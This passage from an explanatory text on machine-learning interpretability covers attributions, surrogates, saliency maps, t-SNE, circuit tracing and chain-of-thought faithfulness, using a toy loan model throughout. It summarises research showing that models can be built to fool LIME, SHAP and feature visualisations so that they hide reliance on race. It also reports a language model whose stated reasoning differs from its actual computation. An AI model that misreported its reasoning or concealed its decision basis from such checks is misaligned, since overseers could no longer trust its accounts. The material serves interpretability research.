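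Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the average output given the features that are already known. This definition can give a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the past applicants with new accounts were exactly those who had missed a payment. Learning that someone has a new account would then raise their expected score, so the missed payment and the new account would each get about 0.12. Many implementations treat the features as independent, which gives the new account 0 again, but they then have to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a new account without a missed payment.

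The formula also requires the model's output for every subset of the features. With 30 features there are over a billion subsets, so developers usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

### Imitating the whole model

To build a global surrogate, a developer collects a broad range of inputs, runs the model on them, and trains a decision tree, a rule list or a formula to reproduce the model's outputs. This training doesn't use the right answers, because the surrogate should copy the model's mistakes too. The developer then compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's on new inputs.

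A decision tree with two questions reproduces every decision of the loan model. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear approximation of the scores is again 0.4A + 0.3B, which accounts for 86% of their variation. LIME gives the same formula when w = 1, because it then weights all cases equally and its surrogate is no longer local.

A surrogate can agree with the original model most of the time and still be useless. If only 5% of applicants have both problems, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the loan model 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals. Rudin's objection that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons would still apply even if the agreement were perfect.

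### One missed payment, several numbers

The methods have now given quite different numbers for the same missed payment, and all of them are correct:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much would the applicant's score fall without the missed payment? | 0.6 |
| What is its share of the difference from an applicant with neither problem? | 0.4 |
| What is its share of the difference from an applicant with only a missed payment? | 0 |
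| How much does a missed payment add on average, counting all four combinations equally? | 0.4 |
| How much does it add on average, counting similar applicants more (w = 0.25)? | 0.52 |

Even the 0 is useful if the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her but approved someone else who had missed a payment, because her debt is the whole answer.

People can make mistakes when they use a number to answer a question it wasn't calculated to answer. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her high debt contributed 0.3 to her score of 0.8, which is its Shapley value relative to an applicant with neither problem. Paying off the debt would lower her score to 0.3 and get her the loan, but she might conclude from the Shapley value that her score would only fall to 0.5 and that the bank would still refuse her.

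### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They considered explanations to disagree when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't count differences in the numbers themselves, since nearly all of them thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

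Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both used the same patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

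They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey seem to choose methods in a similar way. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation, and only ten cited rigorous research.

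Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models lead different methods to "differently false explanations". They may be right, but methods can also disagree without any being wrong. In the loan example, changing only the baseline moved the missed payment from first place to last. A practitioner with two conflicting explanations could therefore work out which question each one answers before deciding which to trust.

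*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more. If the bank dropped the joint term from the loan model, resetting the missed payment, fitting a local surrogate with any w, and computing the Shapley value against someone with neither problem would all give 0.2. But the bank would then have a different model, which might be worse at predicting who repays.

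### Explanations that hide what a model uses

Explanation methods can also agree with one another and all be misleading. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which the model may treat differently from real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used data on reoffending, violent crime and credit to build classifiers that judged real cases purely by race or gender. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP gave explanations that made these classifiers look harmless.

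Slack and colleagues imagined a company trying to get a discriminatory model past a regulator, which most developers aren't trying to do. But their result means that an explanation that doesn't mention race is weak evidence that a model ignores race, at least when the model's suppliers would benefit from hiding that it uses race. Comparing refusal rates among real applicants with similar finances, in line with Krishnan's argument, doesn't have this weakness.

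### What attributions can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that even with an honest developer, many attributions can't be used to answer the questions people most often ask of them. Their results cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

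Two models can give a feature the same attribution but respond differently when it changes. Suppose two models predict risk from debt alone, and both give 0.1 for no debt and 0.5 for a debt of 5,000. In the first, the risk rises steadily with debt, while in the second it climbs to 0.7 at 3,000 and then falls, perhaps because people with larger debts tend to earn more. For someone who owes 5,000, any complete attribution method gives the debt 0.4 in both models, measured against no debt. But paying off 500 lowers the predicted risk in the first model and raises it in the second.

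Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any two local behaviours somebody might want to tell apart, a model with one can have exactly the same attribution as a model with the other. For example, the output might rise with a feature in one model and not depend on it in the other. Anyone who relies only on the attribution therefore can't be sure of telling the two behaviours apart better than by random guessing.

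The theorem requires features that are continuous or take more than a few values, a baseline that includes values outside the range of interest, and models that can represent nonlinear functions, as neural networks can. It therefore doesn't apply to linear models or to the loan model, which has yes-or-no features. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions may still work well for the models people train.

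Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images, but this was a harsh test because it treated single pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions.

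People draw the inferences these results rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. In the loan model, the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0 against one baseline, but removing it lowers the score by 0.6.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If an applicant wants to know whether paying off her debt would be enough for approval, the bank can change that one feature and check the result. This method is simple and exact, but it only helps people who already know what to ask. The newsgroup classifier's developers, for example, might never have thought to test the word "Posting".

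### Several explanations for the same evidence

Running the model doesn't settle every question either. Suppose an auditor can see the bank's decisions but not its scores. Every decision fits the explanation that the model adds 0.4 for a missed payment and 0.3 for high debt, then refuses the loan if the total reaches 0.5. Every decision also fits an incompatible explanation, that the two facts count only when they occur together. The auditor would discover from the scores that the loan model works in neither way.

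Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence about the insides of language models picks out a class of explanations that the available tests can't tell apart, not a single true one. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet. For example, switching off part of a network may change its behaviour, but that doesn't prove that no other part could be responsible. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which changes to the model they tried, and which explanations remain possible.

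### Useful falsehoods

Rudin and others object that an approximation works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs, so it can only be a rationalisation of what the original did. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants both facts but denies that they prevent understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better.

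Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates can be idealisations of this sort. They are simple enough to grasp, and they focus on one causal pattern and leave out others. They also set a feature to zero to show that it makes no important difference, as the gas law does with the forces between molecules. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, people learn that the background hardly mattered, even though the network used it in its calculations. Fleisher concedes that mistakes can be simple too, so a surrogate also has to match the original well in the cases it covers.

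In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also holds that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, and asks what separates idealisation from deception. One of her examples is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. Sullivan reports that the institute later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms.

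The nitrogen model failed because its distortion affected the comparison people wanted to make. The same test applies to the surrogate 0.4A + 0.3B. It leaves out the new account, which is harmless. It also ranks the four kinds of applicant in the right order, so it is good enough for a manager who only wants to know who is riskier. But a bank that used it to set interest rates would overcharge people with one problem and undercharge everyone else.

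Fleisher's comparison is weakest when nobody knows where the approximation stops working. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down. LIME's users can check how well a surrogate fits the altered copies, but those copies are artificial, and a model like the ones Slack and colleagues built can behave quite differently on real people. A surrogate that gives race zero weight would then wrongly indicate that race doesn't affect the model's decisions about them.

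### A replacement for part of a language model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) study the inside of a language model by building an approximation of it, which they call a replacement model. They keep the attention layers but replace the blocks of neurons between them with units that are easier to interpret. They train these units to reproduce the blocks' outputs, with a penalty for having many units active at once. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones.

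For a small model with 18 layers, the largest replacement has 10 million units, of which an average of 88 are active for each word fragment. Its reconstruction error is about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a replacement with 30 million units has an error of 21.7%. When the small model's replacement runs on its own, its top prediction for the next word fragment matches the original's only 50% of the time. This was measured on fragments that the original predicted correctly but without much confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text.

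Half is too low for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement to each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at the original model's values and add an error term to make up the difference wherever the units get a block's output wrong. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

This exact match is true by construction and doesn't show whether the two work the same way. The bank could get the same kind of match from 0.4A + 0.3B, which gives the refused applicant 0.7, by adding an error term of 0.1. The formula would still treat the two problems as separate.

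The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active units influence each other and the output. One prompt names a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and ends after the first letter of its abbreviation. The model completes it with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through units that promote its first letter, to units that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them. This typically removes nine-tenths of the units and other nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

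Error terms have no incoming connections, so whatever passes through them remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues made one example graph with the largest replacement for the small model. In that graph, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt. The same graph reaches 80% on a more lenient score that gives credit for partial explanations.

To check whether the original model works as a graph suggests, the researchers suppress a unit's contribution in that model and measure the effects. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one unit influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. One layer after such a change, the adjusted replacement and the original still responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses that need testing.

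They also describe a case where the replacement's design may hide some of the original model's steps. With separate units for every layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a long chain in which units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Units that span several layers collapse this chain into a single step. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does work through such a chain.

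Anthropic has since released tools for making these graphs and has used them on small open models from Google and Meta. A more basic limitation was that the graphs took attention as given, so they showed what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents ACC++, a method that looks for the signals that cause the model to attend to particular words. It needs only a single run of the original model and no replacement model.

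Researchers may also need replacement models less than they thought. Ameisen and colleagues built theirs partly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and in their tests the new units were substantially easier to interpret than neurons. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers could trace the original model's neurons instead. The paths would consist of parts the model actually has, though there would be many more of them to read.

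## Showing a model in pictures

Pictures of a model can show different things. Charts of behaviour plot the model's output against an input feature. Saliency maps concern a single input, usually an image. Feature visualisations are artificial images that make a chosen part of a network respond strongly. Methods such as t-SNE plot a network's representations of many cases together. Attribution graphs show a replacement for the model rather than the model itself.

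### Charts of behaviour

A partial dependence chart shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for missed payments, an analyst takes a sample of applicants, pretends that none of them has missed a payment, and averages the model's scores. The analyst then pretends that all of them have, and averages again. The height of the line at the value a is

(1/n) Σ f(a, bᵢ, cᵢ)

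where bᵢ and cᵢ are the other features of applicant i, and n is the number of applicants.

If half of the applicants have high debt, the line for the loan model rises from 0.15 to 0.55. But this is the average of two very different lines:

| Applicants | Score without a missed payment | Score with one | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High debt | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average line | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

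A missed payment doesn't add 0.4 to anyone's score. Among people who have missed a payment, the bank refuses only those who also have high debt. But the average line ends above 0.5, the score at which the bank refuses a loan, so a reader might conclude that it refuses all of them. If a missed payment raised the score by 0.2 for people with low debt and lowered it by 0.2 for people with high debt, the two lines would cancel out. The average line would be flat, and missed payments would appear to have no effect.

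Analysts can avoid this by drawing a line for each applicant as well as the average. They can also use a SHAP dependence plot, where each applicant is a dot whose height is the feature's Shapley value. If the four combinations of missed payment and high debt were equally common, the dots for applicants with a missed payment would be at 0.25 if they had high debt and 0.15 if they didn't. The gap is a sign that the effect of a missed payment depends on something else.

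A single curve is enough for an additive model without pair terms, because every applicant's line then has the same shape.

### How data scientists read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether such charts help data scientists find faults. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Each participant had charts from either an additive model or SHAP.

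The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The chart for age then had a spike at 38. Only four of the 11 participants mentioned it, and one of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems they could have found, but they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

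Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and asked them what the chart axes represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so on charts of one feature. The test was strict, since just repeating the axis title did not count as accurate. But about half didn't understand the axis at all, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the right answers.

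About half the people in the survey unknowingly received charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident than people with correct charts that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to deploy it. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

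A survey can't show what people would do with a model they were responsible for, and these results are six years old. But the problem probably persists, since many users in the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't know how to check an explanation.

### Saliency maps

If S(x) is a network's score for some class, such as "cat", the basic saliency map of an image x is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

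A saliency map has one number per pixel, the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Software computes all the numbers in one backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels, and then colours each pixel according to its number.

The gradient describes only very small changes. Lipton warned in 2016 that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Saturation is another problem. Suppose a detector's output is a tenth of the image's total brightness, up to a maximum of 1. An image with 20 bright pixels on a black background gets the maximum, and slightly dimming any one pixel doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore 0 everywhere and the map is blank, even though the output is due entirely to the bright pixels.

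Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the main refinements:

- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to x. The formula is (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. In the detector example, each bright pixel has a gradient of 0.1 for the first half of the path and 0 after that. It gets 0.05, and the 20 pixels together get 1.
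- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers.
- Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer of an image network, which consists of a stack of grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to that grid, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

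### Maps that don't depend on the model

People often judged these methods by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's weights with random numbers as a more objective test. The network then no longer recognises anything, so a map that is supposed to explain what it learned should change.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised an image classifier's weights in 17 stages, starting with the part nearest the output. The saliency maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when all the weights were random. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, a person could still make out the bird after several stages, but which pixels counted for and against the class soon bore no relation to the original map.

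In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the random labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training data, but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape explained the output. They point out that if a map stays the same when a model is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

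"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps that failed its tests to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model. In a simple one-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges are visible in the map even if the weights are random. Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect. A black pixel has the value 0, so gradient × input gives it 0 whatever the model does, and the map of a white digit on a black background is confined to the digit.

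*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results of the weight test depend on the data. In a photograph of one object, an edge detector and a good explanation may well highlight the same thing. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on this test. It highlighted the object that decided the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

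Both results can be right, because a method may respond to what a network learned on some tasks and not on others. A developer debugging a photograph classifier still has good reason to avoid guided backpropagation. The two-object test is stricter because the researchers know which object matters, but it only works on tasks built for the purpose. The reply concedes that nobody knows what the correct map is for ordinary images.

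Researchers still use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed a lot, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a method that used the weights only to generate random dots would also pass the test.

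### Images that excite one unit

Feature visualisation uses the same gradients to change an image instead of colouring it. The software starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that makes a chosen unit respond more:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here a is the unit's activation and η is the size of each step. The results look noisy without further constraints, so researchers add rules that favour more natural images. Some of what people see in the final image therefore comes from these rules.

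In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much these images help people. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly activated some part of a network, and usually others that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

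In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than laypeople. The parts researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks handle natural images. That seems right for this purpose, although synthetic images may still be better for others. The researchers also made the test as easy as they could, since each pair contained one photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low one.

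### Visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations depict almost anything. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation, and used it to switch units between two behaviours. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a donut or the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

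Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that few developers have a reason to do this, so they also examined an ordinary network. They tested whether a visualisation for the class "cat" activates the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class stayed near 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Visualisations therefore activate the "cat" unit through largely different units than photographs do, which makes them poor evidence of how the network recognises cats.

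Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no improved version that only searches for extreme inputs can be reliable for every network. For example, the loan model's highest score is 0.8, for people with both problems, and its lowest is 0.1, for people with neither. A model that scores applicants by 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.3B gives the same people the same highest and lowest scores. But it gives someone with only a missed payment 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the bank would refuse the loan. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which model the bank uses. For neural networks in general, knowing only the extremes isn't enough to reliably tell even whether a new input's output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

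This is consistent with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues found. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible network, while their participants judged one real network and only had to sort extreme cases. They would probably do worse on photographs with moderate activations.

The prediction test has proved useful beyond images. Tigges and colleagues used a similar one for their written descriptions of a language model's neurons.

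### Whether t-SNE exaggerates clusters

A network may represent each case by hundreds or thousands of numbers, which amounts to a point in a space with as many dimensions. t-SNE tries to arrange these points on a page so that neighbours stay neighbours. It first converts the distance d between each pair of cases into an affinity:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every case k other than i. The scale σᵢ controls how far case i's neighbourhood extends, and the algorithm sets it so that every case has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then averages the affinities in the two directions and scales them to give Pᵢⱼ. For points i and j on the page, it uses an affinity Qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + the squared distance between them). It then moves the points to reduce Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ), which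 is zero only if the two sets of affinities match.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on a simple property of the first formula. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the picture, because it multiplies every term of the fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

Suppose cases in the same cluster are 1 apart and cases in different clusters are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 109, which correspond to distances of about 10.05 and 10.44. The data now barely differ from a single cloud, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two separate clusters as before.

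Bergam and colleagues proved that any well-clustered t-SNE picture could also have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters. Using measurements of 2,638 single cells, they constructed a dataset that has much weaker clusters but produces essentially the same picture. So t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and the gap between two clusters in the picture doesn't show how different the groups are.

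t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated well, and added one point at the average of all 400. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than any other point is. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most points, and the two clusters disappeared from the picture.

t-SNE also handles outliers poorly. The first formula gives every case some neighbours, however far away it is, so t-SNE draws even extreme outliers fairly close to the rest. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them from fraudulent users. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with everyone else. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the fraudulent users separate.

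These are partly worst cases, and t-SNE is still useful. Earlier researchers had proved that t-SNE will show round, well-separated clusters if the data contain them. Adding a constant to the squared distances leaves the order of each case's neighbours unchanged, so the weakly clustered dataset had the same nearest neighbours as the real one. Ignoring such constants may help filter out noise in high-dimensional data. Switching methods may not solve the problem, since UMAP, a popular alternative, showed some of the same faults in preliminary tests.

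### Testing explanations on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that problems like those Adebayo and colleagues found are common across the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. It had tested so many places that some matched by chance.

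The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. A standard correction for the number of comparisons removes this effect, but other false findings are harder to remove. Researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. A probe can do much better than chance even on a random network, because the numbers that encode the words already carry a lot of information, and some of it survives random processing.

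The proposed remedy is to compare each finding with a null hypothesis, namely that a network without the relevant learning would give an equally good result. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks and compute

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which just meets the usual threshold of 0.05. In the paper's test with 100 random networks, probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better only at the middle layers.

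The test suits probes better than saliency maps. The paper suggests scoring an attribution method by how well it predicts the effects of changing the input. But a gradient also correctly describes the effects of small changes in a random network, so it might score just as well there. Equal scores would show that the score is not evidence of learning, but the map could still accurately describe a network that has learned nothing.

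Different explanations can also pass the test equally well. The paper's example is a model that copies its input to two places and responds if either copy is on. An explanation that mentions only one copy predicts every output correctly, whichever copy it mentions.

### Correct pictures and useful ones

Lipton complained in 2018 that pictures lack a rigorous standard of correctness. This is least true of charts of a model's behaviour. A partial dependence chart has an exact definition, and anyone with the model can check the chart by running the model again. Even so, many of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues misread correct charts. t-SNE minimises a precisely defined quantity, but that quantity doesn't measure how separate the clusters are, which is what many readers want to know.

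The complaint is most serious for saliency maps, because researchers have not agreed on which pixels a map should highlight. The randomisation tests can reject a map without showing that any other map is right. Feature visualisations have a clearer standard if their purpose is to help people predict what a unit responds to. They do help with this, but ordinary photographs help more.

A picture may not need to be correct if people only use it to get ideas. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming claims about it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its requirements. In the tank story, a map that highlighted the clouds would be useful if it simply led someone to run a test in different weather.

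But someone has to run such a test, and most of the people Kaur and colleagues studied accepted the charts without testing them. Pictures can also fail to suggest the right idea. An investigator looking for fraud in the t-SNE picture of the financial records would have seen nothing unusual.

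## Explaining a model in words

People need some training to read a Shapley chart or a t-SNE plot, but almost anyone can read a sentence, and a refused loan applicant can quote it in a complaint. But false sentences are just as easy to read as true ones. If the bank writes that it refused her because her account is new, she can't tell from the sentence that the toy loan model ignores account age.

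How far she should trust the sentence depends on where it came from. The bank might have trained a second model to write explanations like the ones people write. If a language model made the decision, the bank could have asked it to explain the decision afterwards, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Researchers can also use a language model to describe what individual parts of a network respond to.

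### Learning to explain from people

Lipton's example of a trained explainer, the model that put another model's strategy into words, comes from a system that Krening and colleagues proposed in 2016. The explainer received the other model's internal representation of the situation, s. It learned from human players' explanations, e, and its training maximised

Σ log q(e | s)

where q(e | s) is the probability that the explainer gives to the player's words. The explainer scores well if it says what a person would have said. The formula has no term for why the other model chose its action.

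Suppose the bank trains an explainer this way on 100 letters that its staff wrote to applicants with a missed payment, high debt and a new account. In 60 letters the staff blamed the new account, and in the other 40 they blamed the missed payment and the debt. The explainer's average loss (the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gives to the reason in the letter) is lowest, at about 0.67, when it blames the new account 60% of the time. An explainer that gave the true reason, the missed payment and the debt, 99% of the time would have a loss of about 2.77, so training would make it give the true reason less often.

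If the staff had always given the true reason, the same training would have produced true explanations, but only because the staff's explanations were true. If the bank later retrained the loan model so that it no longer used debt, the explainer would probably go on citing debt until it was trained on new letters. The representation s may well contain enough information to work out the real reason, but training doesn't reward the explainer for using that information unless people's explanations depend on it.

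Lipton also describes a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec that ties the words more closely to the computation. It predicts users' product ratings from hidden factors and also learns the topics of written reviews. The factors and topics share the same numbers, and training alternates between improving the rating predictions and improving the fit to the review text. The system can then explain why a product suits a user by listing the most typical words of the topics on which the two match. These words belong to factors that affected the predicted rating. But someone still has to decide what each list of words stands for, and Lipton notes that other researchers have questioned this way of reading topics.

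### Explanations given after the answer

A large language model can explain its answers without a second model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The attribution graph, which traces influences through a simplified replacement for the model, showed a different method with two parallel paths. On one path, units for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a unit for sums near 92. On the other, a unit for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a unit for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The model had combined the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the graph showed no carrying.

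Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add by developing whatever internal steps produced the right answers. If so, its explanations have the same weakness as those of Krening's system, although nobody set out to train an explainer.

In another of their cases, the model's explanation was more accurate. The researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and asked the model which other symptom would be best to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, and explained that it suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain that word, but units for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them,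 the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. So the diagnosis it gave as its reason had contributed to its answer.

A few cases can't show how often such explanations are right. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to write about the successful ones.

### Reasoning written before the answer

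The chain of thought that many language models write before they answer doesn't fit neatly into Lipton's division between transparency and post hoc explanation. The model takes this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can help determine the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But most of the computation still happens inside the network as it generates each word.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose a language model refuses loans by the same rule as the toy model, to people with both a missed payment and high debt, and writes out its reasoning first. Its reasoning about the refused applicant could fail each condition in a different way:

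| Condition | What it requires | How the reasoning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Every step makes a difference to the answer | The model lists the new account as a third reason, but would have refused her without it |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the reasoning | The model settles on a refusal and then writes reasons to fit |
| Completeness | The reasoning includes every critical cause | The model mentions the missed payment but not the debt |
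| Soundness | The steps meet normal standards of good reasoning | The model infers from one missed payment that she never pays on time |

An explanation can be complete without describing every calculation in the network. Barez and colleagues cite Fleisher's view that an idealised account can be enough for understanding if it includes the important causes and gets the relations between them right.

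Soundness fits less well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, because the model may have reasoned badly. The second statement seems right, because if a model turns down the applicant on the basis of a bad inference and writes that inference down, its account is faithful.

### Planting a hint

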